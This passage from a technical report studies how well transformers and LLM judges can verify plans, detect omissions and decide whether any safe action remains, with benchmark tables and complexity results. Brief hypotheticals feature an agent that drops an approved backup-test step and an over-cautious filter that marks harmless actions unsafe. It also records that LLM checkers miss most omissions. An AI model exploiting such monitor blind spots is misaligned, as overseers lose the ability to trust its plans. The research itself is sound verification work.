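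C\*-RASP, which Sarrof and colleagues introduce for this purpose, divides the symbols into two groups. The names of fact and action types form a fixed group, and a program can test for each of them directly. Object names form a group that can grow, and a program can only compare them with one another. It does so with a match predicate, which tests whether the symbols near one position equal the symbols near another. (It can also test whether object numbers differ by a fixed amount, but plan verification doesn't need this.)

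For example, one precondition of the step "pick up ball 140 in room 7 with gripper 1" is that ball 140 is in room 7. The program looks for earlier facts of that type, or actions that affect them, with the same ball and room in the corresponding slots. It counts the matches and needs no other information about ball 140.

An attention head can count matches by giving the same high score to every match and to a special symbol at the start of the input, and much lower scores to everything else. The start symbol carries a value of 1 and everything else carries 0, so the head outputs 1/(1 + m), where m is the number of matches. The output is 1 with no match and about ½ with one, however many irrelevant actions the plan contains. Telling 20 matches from 21 is harder, because the outputs differ by only about 0.002. The construction needs the logarithmic scaling of scores described earlier. It also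 needs to compute a function close to 1/x, which an ordinary feed-forward step can only approximate.

The theorems for the two settings have the same form:

- **Fixed set of objects.** C-RASP with local and periodic information about positions has a program for every delete-free and every well-formed planning domain. For some general STRIPS domains, and for some with conditional effects, it has none.
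- **Growing set of objects.** The same is true of C\*-RASP with local information about positions.

If such a program exists, an idealised learner is guaranteed to eventually generalize to longer plans and, in the second setting, to more objects. The learner resembles the one in the previous section, but its training inputs also use a limited range of objects. Unlike that learner, it considers only transformers that treat all object names alike, so none of them can attach a special meaning to "ball 12". In real training, shifting the object numbers at random can encourage a transformer to treat the names alike.

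As with C-RASP, the absence of a program is evidence against generalization rather than proof, and the theory leaves out rotary encodings.

### Training on 100 steps and testing on 200

To test the predictions, Sarrof and colleagues trained 8-layer transformers with the GPT-2 architecture and learned absolute positional encodings. Each network read an initial state, a plan and a goal, then output "correct" or "incorrect". The training plans had 11 to 100 actions, and the longer test plans had 101 to 200. Half of the plans were valid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

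The third planning domain, after Colors and Lights Out, was Heavy Grippers. A robot carries balls between rooms and needs a charged battery to lift a heavy one. Moving charges the battery, while lifting a heavy ball or dropping any ball drains it. The well-formed version adds preconditions that rule out redundant effects, so the robot can move only when the battery is flat. The delete-free version removes every effect that makes a fact false, so a ball that has been in two rooms counts as being in both.

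In separate tests, they increased either the number of objects or the length of the plan:

| Planning domain | Test plans | Well-formed | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 100 actions, 13 objects | 99.98% | 80.2% (general STRIPS) |
| Colors | 100 actions, 15 objects | 99.5% | 66.6% (general STRIPS) |
| Colors | 181–200 actions, 15 objects | 99.3% | 63.5% (general STRIPS) |
| Heavy Grippers | 100 actions, 121–140 objects | 100% | 96.2% (delete-free) |
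| Heavy Grippers | 180–199 actions, 140 objects | 98.1% | 90.1% (delete-free) |

On Colors, both versions reached nearly perfect accuracy at the training lengths, though the networks learned the well-formed version much sooner. A test set with plans of those lengths would therefore have shown almost no difference between a checker that stays accurate on longer plans and one that doesn't. The accuracies don't separate missed exceptions from false alarms, so a network with 63.5% accuracy could be approving anywhere from none to 73% of the invalid plans.

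The networks stayed at chance on Lights Out with conditional effects, even on plans of the training lengths and with a fixed board of 25 lights. The theorem predicts that networks won't generalize to longer plans, but here they didn't learn the task at all. This is unsurprising because the task contains parity, and the weights that solve parity are fragile.

These results were obtained under good conditions. Each dataset had between 180,000 and 1.72 million training examples, and the researchers kept the checkpoint that did best on validation plans, which included longer ones. They also left out one run on the general version of Colors because it never became accurate at the training lengths.

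The experiments test the goal check better than the step check. In Colors and Lights Out, every invalid plan could be carried out in full but missed the goal. Only Heavy Grippers had plans with a false precondition, always in the last action. No network had to detect an impossible step well before the end, such as step 60 of 200, and still reject the plan after processing the rest. The C-RASP program handles such plans, but the experiments don't show that the trained networks do.

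The goal check in Heavy Grippers was difficult, however. The goal listed the final room of every ball, and the longer plans had between 60 and 170 balls. Incomplete plans left exactly one goal fact unmet, so the networks had to find a single exception in a long list. They did so even when the list was longer than any in training.

### Rewriting Lights Out

The well-formed version of Lights Out describes the same puzzle but has a separate action for each on/off combination of the lights that a press affects. "Press the corner light" becomes eight actions, such as "press the corner light when it and its right-hand neighbour are off and the light below is on". Every action now has definite effects, each of which changes a light, so a checker can verify a plan by counting. Accuracy rose from chance to nearly perfect at both training and test lengths.

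The price is a larger set of actions. On a board of five by five, the original version has one action type and 25 possible presses. The rewritten version has 512 actions:

| Position of the light | Lights of this kind | Lights a press affects | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 4 | 3 | 4 × 2³ = 32 |
| Edge | 12 | 4 | 12 × 2⁴ = 192 |
| Interior | 9 | 5 | 9 × 2⁵ = 288 |

This growth is exponential in the number of lights that a single press affects. Sarrof and colleagues overstate it by describing it as exponential in the size of the grid. A press never affects more than five lights, so a ten-by-ten board needs only 2,592 actions. If a press toggled 20 lights, it would need about a million versions.

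Rewriting also moves some of the work to the plan's writer, who has to keep track of the board because each action's name now includes which lights are on when the agent presses. The checker only has to confirm that the names are consistent. This resembles a chain of thought, except that the intermediate results come with the plan.

The same method would work for the general version of Colors. "Add red" would become two actions, "add red to a bag without it" and "add red to a bag that has it", the second of which would have no effect. The equivalent in a log of access rights is to record whether each "grant" changed anything.

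The nearly perfect score on the rewritten puzzle is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sarrof and colleagues made the invalid plans by replacing the last press of a valid plan with a different press that was possible at that point. Just before the last press of a valid plan, the only lights still on are the ones that press will turn off, so the action's name shows that every light it affects is on. Any other press would affect at least one light that is off, and its name would show that too. A network could therefore classify every plan from the last action alone, without counting anything. The reported accuracies don't rule this out. The theorem doesn't depend on the experiment, and the Colors data have no such obvious shortcut.

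### Expressible, but often not learned

A transformer with hard attention can verify general STRIPS plans of any length, as long as the set of possible facts is fixed. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) gives a construction with one attention head for each fact. At every step that has the fact as a precondition, the head attends to the most recent earlier action that affected the fact, and marks the step as invalid if that action made the fact false. A second round of attention checks whether any step was marked.

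The construction represents the initial state and the goal as extra actions in the plan, so neither needs special treatment. Actions added at the start make the initial facts true, and "test" actions added at the end have the goal facts as preconditions, which makes an unmet goal a false precondition like any other.

In the general version of Colors, a hand-built network can be right at every length, while trained networks fell from nearly perfect accuracy to 63.5%. This is the clearest case in the report so far of a universal condition that networks can express but don't learn through standard training in a form that holds on longer inputs. The comparison is imperfect because the hand-built network uses hard attention and the trained ones used softmax.

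Núñez-Molina and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison within a single architecture, a trainable network that copies the construction, with one head per fact and parameters for each action's preconditions and effects. Some setting of the parameters is guaranteed to solve the task exactly, but training often failed to find it when initial states could vary freely. Average accuracy over three runs, even on the training data, was 54% for a task with eight stackable blocks and 16% for the larger of two mazes.

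A less specialised network did much better: an ordinary transformer without positional encodings, with stick-breaking attention instead of softmax. Each earlier position has a score between 0 and 1, and the head works backwards from the most recent one, giving each a share of the remaining weight equal to its score. If the most recent relevant action scores 1, it gets all the remaining weight, however many relevant actions came before it. Softmax would divide the weight among all the actions with the same score. Stick-breaking attention thus favours the most recent match, much as the hand-built network does, but gradient descent can train it.

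Núñez-Molina and colleagues compared it with two softmax transformers on five planning domains. One used sinusoidal positional encodings, which are fixed waves, and the other used rotary encodings. Training sequences had up to 50 actions and test sequences up to 200, apart from the extra actions for initial and goal facts. (For the maze the limits were 200 and 400.) A sequence counted as correct only if the network judged every action in it correctly. All three networks scored at least 99.4% on the training data, but their test scores were very different:

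| Planning domain | Stick-breaking | Softmax, rotary | Softmax, sinusoidal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 99.8% | 36.3% | 23.7% |
| Ferry | 99.9% | 53.0% | 25.8% |
| Sliding tiles | 99.7% | 40.2% | 25.3% |
| Maze | 95.8% | 57.8% | 51.0% |
| Logistics | 98.7% | 41.2% | 28.1% |

The sinusoidal networks in the last column were probably right on sequences no longer than the longest in training, and almost never right on longer ones. The researchers chose test lengths uniformly between zero and the maximum, so about a quarter of the test sequences, or about half in the maze, were within the training range. The networks' scores are close to these shares.

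Both softmax networks failed on longer Ferry sequences, even though Ferry is well-formed and counting is therefore enough. The counting theory doesn't apply to either network, because it covers only learned absolute positional encodings or none. The scoring was also much stricter than in Sarrof and colleagues' experiments, since a network had to judge every action and report the final value of every fact. Either difference could explain the failures. The result shows that standard training can miss a counting solution that exists, and rotary encodings are more relevant to deployed models than the encodings the theory covers.

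The failed networks had still learned what the actions do. Núñez-Molina and colleagues asked each network which facts were true at every point in the short training sequences, and reconstructed each action's preconditions and effects from the answers. An ordinary planning program using these rules solved between 98% and 100% of the test problems, even when the rules came from a softmax network. A conventional program can apply the rules step by step over a long plan, but the networks couldn't do so reliably.

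### A fact that must never become true

Many safety rules, such as "Customer data are never outside the company," require that some fact never be true while the agent carries out a plan. Neither paper discusses such rules, so what follows is an inference from their definitions and theorems.

If no action has conditional effects, the rule is easy to check. A fact that is false at the start can become true only when the agent takes an action that makes it true. The plan therefore obeys the rule exactly when the fact is absent from the initial state and no action in the plan has it as an effect. (If the plan stops early because a step is impossible, this test may reject a plan that would never have reached the forbidden action, but it won't approve a bad one.)

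This is the original "no item is forbidden" condition, where "forbidden" means "makes the fact true". A three-line C-RASP program can check it, even in general STRIPS domains where no C-RASP program can do full verification. It has the same weaknesses as before, including the small signal that a single exception leaves in a long list.

A weaker rule can be harder to check. The rule "Customer data are not outside the company when the plan ends" allows a plan to send data out and take them back, so the checker must find the last action that did either. Under the "never" rule, the checker can ignore actions after a violation because they can't undo it.

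Rules about two facts at once also require knowing what is true at each moment. Suppose the database must never be unlocked while an outside connection is open. In a well-formed domain, a program can work out both facts at every step by counting, and then confirm that the number of steps at which both are true is 0. In a general STRIPS domain, these two plans have the same totals:

- unlock, unlock, lock, connect
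- unlock, lock, unlock, connect

The first obeys the rule and the second breaks it.

Conditional effects can make even a rule about one fact hard to check. Suppose one command toggles encryption, which is on at the start, and another uploads a file, which exposes customer data only if encryption is off. An upload is then safe exactly when the number of earlier toggles is even. Splitting "upload" into "upload encrypted" and "upload unencrypted", and the toggle in the same way, would make the rule checkable by counting. However, the checker must also verify that the labels are true, or an agent that wrote "upload encrypted" after an odd number of toggles would pass.

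All of this relies on a complete and correct description of what each action does, which is a strong assumption outside a puzzle. STRIPS assumes that an action has no effects beyond those listed in its description. If compressing the logs also sends a copy to a supplier's server, but the description omits this, even a perfect checker will approve the plan.

Other agents cause a similar problem. A plan might give a contractor access to a folder of customer data, and the contractor might then copy the data outside the company. No action in the agent's plan has the effect "customer data are outside the company", so the count is 0 even though the rule is broken. Counting the grant of access as a violation would also forbid many harmless plans.

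If an action can succeed or fail, the same plan can lead to different states, and a condition that something never happens must hold in all of them. To rule out a single fact, the checker can still look for any action that might make it true. This isn't enough for a combination of facts, because the combination may arise only if one step fails and a later one succeeds. A plan with 20 steps that can each succeed or fail has more than a million possible outcomes.

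## Noticing that something is missing

A plan can be unsafe because it leaves out a step. Suppose a manager approves the database agent's plan to make a new backup, test it and delete the old ones, but the agent then submits a plan without the test. No step in the submitted plan is forbidden, so a checker can find the fault only by comparing it with the approved plan.

"Nothing was left out" means that every item in the original has a match in the copy:

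∀x ∈ original, ∃y ∈ copy: x matches y.

An exception here is an omission, an item in the original that has no match in the copy. (If items repeat, the copy must also contain each one at least as many times as the original does.) "Nothing was added" is the same condition with the original and the copy swapped, so in logical terms neither is harder to check. But a reader can sometimes spot an added item without seeing the original, such as "tighten the bolts" in a bread recipe. Noticing that salt is missing from the recipe requires the original, or knowledge of what bread usually contains.

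### AbsenceBench

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 language models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its elements removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The benchmark has 4,302 instances, with an average of about 5,000 tokens for the two versions together. It uses three kinds of document:

- poems of 100 to 1,000 lines;
- sequences of numbers in ascending, descending or random order;
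- GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code.

The score is F1, which penalises both missed omissions and false alarms. If a model correctly reports c missing lines, overlooks m and wrongly reports f, its F1 is 2c/(2c + m + f). A model that repeated the whole original would find every omission but score only about 18%.

The best average scores were 71.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 69.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both with extended thinking. No model scored above 40% on pull requests. Thinking added 7.6 points for Gemini and 2.7 for Claude, and used about 8,000 extra tokens per document. These scores are now out of date, as a later model has nearly solved two of the three kinds of document.

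Fu and colleagues also tested three of the models on two variants of the task. In one, the words "missing line" marked each gap. In the other, the copy contained extra lines, and the model had to list those instead.

| Document | Model | Lines removed | Lines removed, gaps marked | Lines inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 87.4% | 99.5% |
| Poems | GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2% | 50.4% | 99.5% |
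| Poems | Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 60.7% | 99.5% |
| Pull requests | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.7% | 64.9% | 97.1% |
| Pull requests | GPT-4.1-mini | 31.3% | 46.8% | 92.1% |
| Pull requests | Llama 4 Maverick | 29.0% | 46.8% | 86.2% |

On average, the models scored 57 points lower on removed lines than on inserted ones. The comparison isn't quite fair because the inserted lines were about Harry Potter and the prompt mentioned this. A model could find them without looking at the original.

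When Fu and colleagues varied the share of missing lines from zero to a half, scores also tended to be lower for documents with fewer omissions. They suggest that a model can copy out consecutive missing lines more easily than isolated ones. But part of the effect probably comes from how F1 is calculated. Suppose a model finds 80% of the missing lines and wrongly reports 5% of the lines that are present. Its F1 is 86% if half of the lines are missing, 71% if a tenth are, and 24% if one in a hundred is. The model's error rates are the same in all three cases, but false reports make up a larger share of its answer when fewer lines are missing.

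### The "no key for a gap" explanation

Fu and colleagues suggest that transformers struggle with omissions because attention has nothing to attend to in a gap. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Attention reads only from positions in the input, each of which has a key.
2. A removed line has no position in the copy.
3. So no attention head can attend to the gap.
4. To detect an omission, a head must attend to the gap.
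5. So attention cannot easily detect omissions.

The first three statements are true, but the fourth is false. The removed line still has a position in the original, and a head at that position can search the copy for a match. If it finds none, the line is missing from the copy.

A special marker at the start of the copy makes a failed search visible. Attention from each line of the original scores matching lines in the copy 2, the marker 1 and everything else 0. With hard attention, the head reads a 1 from a matching line if any exists, and otherwise a 0 from the marker. A second layer then checks whether any line of the original received a 0. Two layers are enough at any length, as they were for checking that some rule blocks every action.

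Under future masking, this construction works only if the copy comes first. In AbsenceBench the original comes first. A network can then work from the copy's side instead, by comparing each line's predecessor in the two versions. If the original is A, B, C, D and the copy is A, B, D, the comparison looks like this:

| Line of the copy | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line before it in the copy | start | A | B |
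| Line before it in the original | start | A | C |

D follows a different line in each version, so something is missing just before D. With an end marker added to both versions, the model can detect missing final lines too. This method assumes that the lines are all different and that the copy keeps their order. If the copy is shuffled, the model can search both versions from the tokens of its answer, since these come after both.

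Document order may also explain some of the contrast between removed and inserted lines. When the original comes first, the model can check an inserted line against it while processing that line and find no match, but it processes a removed line before it has seen the copy. Fu and colleagues tried two prompt layouts, both with the original first. Putting the copy first would give removed lines the advantage and show how much the order matters.

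The gains from marking the gaps are weaker evidence for the missing-key explanation than they seem. A marker shows where the gap is, which should help whatever the cause of the difficulty. If the lack of a key were the whole problem, marking the gaps should have brought scores close to those for inserted lines, but GPT-4.1-mini scored only 50.4% on poems with marked gaps, compared with 99.5% for insertions.

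Later results are stronger evidence against the explanation. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on machine-readable descriptions of benchmarks, includes a rerun of AbsenceBench with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences without any markers in the gaps. On pull requests it scored 23.4% or 44.7%, depending on the prompt, and a missing key can't explain why changing the prompt nearly doubles the score.

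In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found another reason why missing lines are hard to find in pull requests. They inserted a space after the first character of some words and code names in both versions. The more spaces they inserted, the better GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 became at finding missing lines, although nothing was added where the lines had been removed. They think the spaces help by breaking up long code names such as "getUserByEmailAndPassword".

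### Weak signal or wrong lesson

Since suitable weights exist, a model that fails must either have too weak a signal or never have been trained towards the right method. The signal could be weak because a search that should fail may still find a near match, and because softmax attention disperses as the copy gets longer. Training could have failed to lead to the right method because ordinary text constantly rewards a model for retrieving what is there, but probably seldom for reporting what isn't. Fu and colleagues found that scores on poems fell with length, which is consistent with either explanation.

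A model can find the right position and still answer wrongly. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) describes a task in which models judge whether a letter matches the one a fixed number of lines earlier. When they wrongly answered "no match", the most important attention heads attended elsewhere in only 7% to 16% of cases, so the error usually came in using what the heads had found. In a search for omissions, the same error would lead the model to report a line as missing when it was there.

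*No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the role of training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, separately on each of 22 tasks, with 20,000 examples for most tasks and inputs of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. One task follows AbsenceBench, with the copy in its original order. Another shuffles two nearly identical collections, so finding the unmatched items may require comparing every item in one with every item in the other.

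Singhal and colleagues also tried a restricted form of attention that takes less computation. Each document can attend only to itself, and only the question and answer can attend to everything. Training with restricted attention alone worked poorly on the shuffled task. When they used full attention for a gradually shrinking share of the training batches, F1 rose by an average of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both versions used restricted attention when tested, so the architecture could do the task much better than it did after the first kind of training.

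Training didn't solve the problem of length, however. At 128,000 tokens, four times the longest training input, the model kept only 4% to 14% of its 32,000-token score on the shuffled task and four others that require many comparisons. (Three quarters of Qwen3.5's layers use a recurrent mechanism instead of ordinary attention, so these results may not carry over exactly to a pure transformer.)

A cleaner experiment would start with a transformer that fails to notice omissions at some length and fine-tune it on documents of that length. Half of the copies would be complete and half would lack exactly one line. The complete copies matter because AbsenceBench and the needle tests nearly always contain something to find. If the errors disappeared, the original failure would have been due to training. If they persisted, the experimenter could fine-tune a second version with its attention scores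 multiplied by the logarithm of the input length. An improvement would point to a weak signal.

### All, some and no

Earlier experiments suggest that "for all" is not what makes omissions hard to notice. In *Identifying the limits of transformers when performing model-checking with natural language*, Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2023) trained transformers to judge whether a sentence was true of a small imaginary world. The input described up to four people, their professions and moods, and who liked or admired whom. The sentences used words such as "all", "some" and "no", as in "Some judge warns no juror who hates him".

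If the worlds had been random, most "all" and "no" sentences would have been false, and a model could have guessed the answer from the quantifier alone. So Madusanka and colleagues picked the answer first, then generated worlds until one matched it. They also removed sentences that were true only because nobody had the profession they named.

The largest model, T5-large, was trained on 500,000 examples. On sentences with one quantifier, it was right 95.8% of the time for "all" and 95.4% for "some". No separate figure was given for "no", which the formulas treat as "all … are not". Accuracy fell to 80.8% with two quantifiers, whichever two they were. "Nothing was left out" also has two quantifiers, which may be part of why it is hard to judge. But the sentences with two quantifiers also involved relations between people, such as who admires whom, which are harder to learn than professions.

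Accuracy fell sharply when the test worlds had more people than those in training:

| Kind of sentence | Up to 4 people | 5 people | 6 people | 8 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Every musician is an artist" | 99.8% | 92.2% | 87.5% | 76.1% |
| "All teachers remember some engineer" | 81.8% | 67.6% | 63.2% | 55.6% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Adding four more professions, moods or relations instead of four people lowered accuracy by at most four points. The models had apparently learned what the words mean in a world of four people, but not a procedure that works for eight. They are small and long out of date, but this is the familiar failure of length generalization.

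### What models miss in 2026

No AbsenceBench scores seem to be available for the strongest models of late 2026. In June, the leaderboard on AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash first. Given Claude Sonnet 4's results, these models can probably find missing lines in poems and missing numbers in sequences almost perfectly.

Tong and colleagues ran a more recent comparison on legal contracts, pull requests and long sets of maths problems. They matched inserted lines to each document's style, so the lines did not stand out as Harry Potter text would. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 found nearly all the lines inserted into pull requests, but were far from perfect at finding removed ones. On contracts, extended thinking consistently helped GPT-5.2 but mostly did not help Gemini.

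Omissions are much harder to find when texts must be matched by meaning. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check clinical notes against consultation transcripts, using pairs of notes that were identical except for a single error in one. A judge from the GPT family, told to look for both unsupported statements and missing information, ranked the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 54% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%.

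In practice, a checker sees one note without an error-free version to compare it with. The set-up that did best on the pairs flagged only 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, so it could barely tell the two groups apart. These judges had to answer without reasoning first, which is how many companies run such checks to save time and money.

Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The model thus starts from the original and writes out its search as a chain of thought. With one such prompt, which also allowed it to reason, the model flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete ones. When it checked each fact in a separate step, it flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, respectively. The model still missed most omissions with both methods, especially when the note mentioned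 the fact again somewhere else.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models as reviewers of lists of acceptable answers, such as all the synonyms that fit a sentence. The reviewer has no original to compare the list with, so it has to think of the missing answers itself. When two answers were missing, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters recovered them only 10% to 15% of the time, although they suggested about one unnecessary addition for every complete list. These models caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. For GPT-5.1 the ratio was about 1.5, and a gap remained even on lists where an exact rule determined which answers belonged.

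## What "no safe action remains" means and how much computation it takes

A reviewer who looks for missing synonyms has to search a domain that isn't in the input. An agent that asks whether any safe action remains may have to do the same, depending on what the question means. "No safe action remains" can make at least four different claims about the database agent:

1. Every listed action carries an "unsafe" mark. If an over-cautious filter has marked all four actions, including log compression, this is true.
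2. Every listed action breaks a listed rule. This is false whatever the filter did, because compressing the logs breaks no rule.
3. Every possible combination of moves breaks a rule. The agent might free space by many small moves, such as keeping or archiving each of its large files, and nobody has listed the combinations.
4. Every action leads to harm sooner or later, whatever the agent does next. Suppose compression frees enough space for one day, and the agent can do it only once. Tomorrow it must break a rule or let the database stop. The claim is then true, even though compression breaks no rule today.

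| Claim about | Domain | Exception | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| marks | the listed actions | an unmarked action | fixed depth |
| rules | the listed actions | an action that breaks no rule | fixed depth |
| combinations | all combinations of moves | a combination that breaks no rule | coNP-complete |
| futures | all courses of action | a course that stays safe | graph search or a game if the states are listed, PSPACE-complete or harder if they aren't |

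A single AND gate is enough to decide whether the claim about marks is true, and two attention layers are enough for the claim about rules if a query and a key can match an action with a rule that blocks it. In both cases, the input contains the whole domain.

### Combinations that nobody has listed

Suppose the agent can archive any of 40 large files, under rules such as "at least one of files 3, 8 and 12 must stay" and "files 3 and 5 can't both stay". A page or two of these rules covers 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Checking one proposed combination is easy, since it only has to obey every rule on the page. Confirming that no combination works is much harder, because the rules can conflict in ways that don't show up in any small group of them. Here is a tiny case with two files, A and B:

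- At least one of them stays.
- At least one of them goes.
- If A stays, B stays.
- If B stays, A stays.

Each rule excludes exactly one of the four combinations. Any three of the rules leave one combination open, but all four together leave none.

Deciding whether no combination works is a problem in coNP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof. Here the proof is one safe combination, which takes 40 bits to write down. A "yes" answer may have no short proof. If rules can mention three files, the problem is also coNP-complete, which means that every other problem in coNP translates into it. A fast algorithm exists if no rule mentions more than two files.

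Kolaitis and Sengupta note that every problem in TC0 is also in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. If a single pass with logarithmic precision could judge every such set of rules, a coNP-complete problem would be in P, and P would equal NP. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

### Futures that all end in harm

Roboticists have studied the claim about futures in the case of moving vehicles. *Inevitable collision states* introduced the concept and defines it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision* (2020) gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 metres from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no braking or steering can prevent a collision.

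The simplest case is a vehicle moving in a straight line toward a wall. Its strongest braking reduces its speed by 1 unit per second, so stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/2. At speed 10 it needs 50 units, so it cannot avoid hitting a wall 40 units away but can still stop before one 60 units away. A checker that tests only whether the vehicle is touching the wall would detect no problem in either case.

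A state is in the region of inevitable collision if every choice of controls eventually puts the vehicle inside an obstacle. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) points out that a single path that stays clear is enough to show that a state is outside this region. The path has to stay clear forever, so a finite description of it must end in something the vehicle can keep doing indefinitely, such as standing still for a car or flying in a circle for an aeroplane.

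Which states are doomed depends heavily on whether stopping is safe. LaValle notes that in a system without drift, which stays where it is unless something moves it, the only doomed states are those already in collision. An agent that edits documents may be in this position, because it can stop and leave everything as it is. The database agent isn't, because the disk keeps filling while the agent does nothing.

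In control theory, *Safe Value Functions* (2021) defines the viability kernel as the set of states from which a controller can avoid failure for all time. A controller that only avoids immediate failure may still enter a state from which later failure is certain. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines an action as viable if it keeps the system inside the kernel. In these terms, no safe action remains exactly when the current state is outside the kernel.

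Planning researchers have a related notion, the dead end, which is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) gives the example of a box stuck in a corner in Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets. The box can never move again, so if the corner isn't a target, the player can no longer win, though nothing worse will happen. An agent in a dead end can therefore stay safe forever even though it can't finish its task.

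### When every state is on the list

If the input lists all the states and says where each action leads, a short algorithm finds the viable ones. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes it for a grid of states:

1. Start with all states that haven't failed and all actions that don't fail at once.
2. Remove every action that leads to a state no longer on the list.
3. Remove every state that has no actions left.
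4. Repeat the last two steps until nothing changes.

The database agent's case takes two rounds. In tomorrow's state the logs are already compressed, and every action either breaks a rule or lets the database stop, so the first round removes that state. Today's only harmless action leads there, so the second round removes today's state. If compression delayed the problem by 100 days instead of one, it would take about 100 rounds to remove today's state. A fixed number of layers can carry out one round, but the number of rounds can grow with the number of states.

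Faster methods exist, but the problem is still difficult for a single pass. If the agent alone decides what happens, the question is whether some path leads to a loop that avoids harm. This is a form of graph reachability, the problem of whether one point in a network leads to another. Reachability lies outside TC0 if TC0 is smaller than NC1.

When the outcome depends on other people's choices, the search becomes a game. Suppose the agent can ask a manager to approve a bigger disk, and the manager may refuse. A path to safety exists, but the agent can take it only if the manager approves. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) gives an algorithm for actions with several possible outcomes. It discards an action if any outcome is a known dead end, marks a state as a dead end if the remaining actions give no path to the goal, and repeats.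 The algorithm discards the request if a refusal leaves no time for anything else, but keeps it if the agent can ask again, because some sequence of outcomes leads to approval.

That is reasonable when refusals are random, but too optimistic if the manager will always refuse. Against an opponent, the agent needs a strategy that works for every reply. Deciding whether it has one is P-complete, so a computer can do it in polynomial time, but a single transformer pass can do it for inputs of every length only if TC0 equals P.

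### When a short description covers too many states

Real agents rarely receive a list of states. In STRIPS, the planning formalism from the earlier section, 300 facts that can each be true or false give 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁰. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains both NP and coNP.

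The shortest plan may have exponentially many steps, which can make it too long to write down. Bylander's algorithm saves memory by never storing the whole plan. To decide whether one state can be reached from another in at most N steps, it tries every state as a possible midpoint and checks in the same way whether each half can be completed in at most N/2 steps. It stores only one midpoint at a time for each level of halving. For 300 facts and plans of up to 2³⁰⁰ steps, that is about 300 midpoints of 300 bits each, or about 11 kilobytes, but the running time is impractically long.

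For the other direction, Bylander turns any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory into a planning problem. Facts record the memory's contents, and actions carry out the machine's steps. A planner that could solve every such planning problem could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE.

The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two preconditions, both of which require facts to be true, and at most two effects. The problem becomes NP-complete if actions can only make facts true, and solvable in polynomial time if preconditions can also only require facts to be true.

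The negation of a PSPACE-complete problem is also PSPACE-complete, so deciding that no plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding that every course of action eventually ends in harm. Verifying a given plan is much easier. A transformer with hard attention can verify any given STRIPS plan for a fixed set of facts, but a claim about all plans doesn't come with a single plan to check.

The limit on a single pass here doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta place TC0 inside LOGSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of working memory, and a classical theorem shows that LOGSPACE is smaller than PSPACE. Therefore, no fixed set of weights with logarithmic precision can decide in a single pass, for planning problems of every size, whether a plan exists. The theorem doesn't give the size at which a particular network must fail.

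Uncertainty makes the problem harder. According to *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning*, a program that may guess can, in polynomial time, find and verify a plan of fixed length that might work. Deciding whether some plan will work whatever happens is harder, and in general complete for a class that contains both NP and coNP. If an opponent can respond to each move and the states have a compact description, deciding whether the agent can stay safe is complete for exponential time.

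### What a chain of thought adds

A chain of thought gives the network more successive steps. How much this helps depends on how the length of the chain grows with the input length n. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the known results:

| Length of the chain | What transformers can decide |
|---|---|
| proportional to log n | nothing outside TC0 |
| proportional to n | every problem solvable in linear time, and nothing that requires more than quadratic time |
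| a fixed power of n | exactly the problems in P |
| unlimited | anything a computer can decide |

The middle two rows assume averaging hard attention and logarithmic precision. A chain of logarithmic length adds so little because few such chains are possible. Ten binary tokens, for example, can form only 1,024 chains. A constant-depth circuit can test all the possible chains in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the network would have generated.

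Longer chains can record the run of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. To continue the run, the transformer must find the symbol under the machine's head. It adds up the head's earlier movements to get the head's position, finds the last step when the head was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then.

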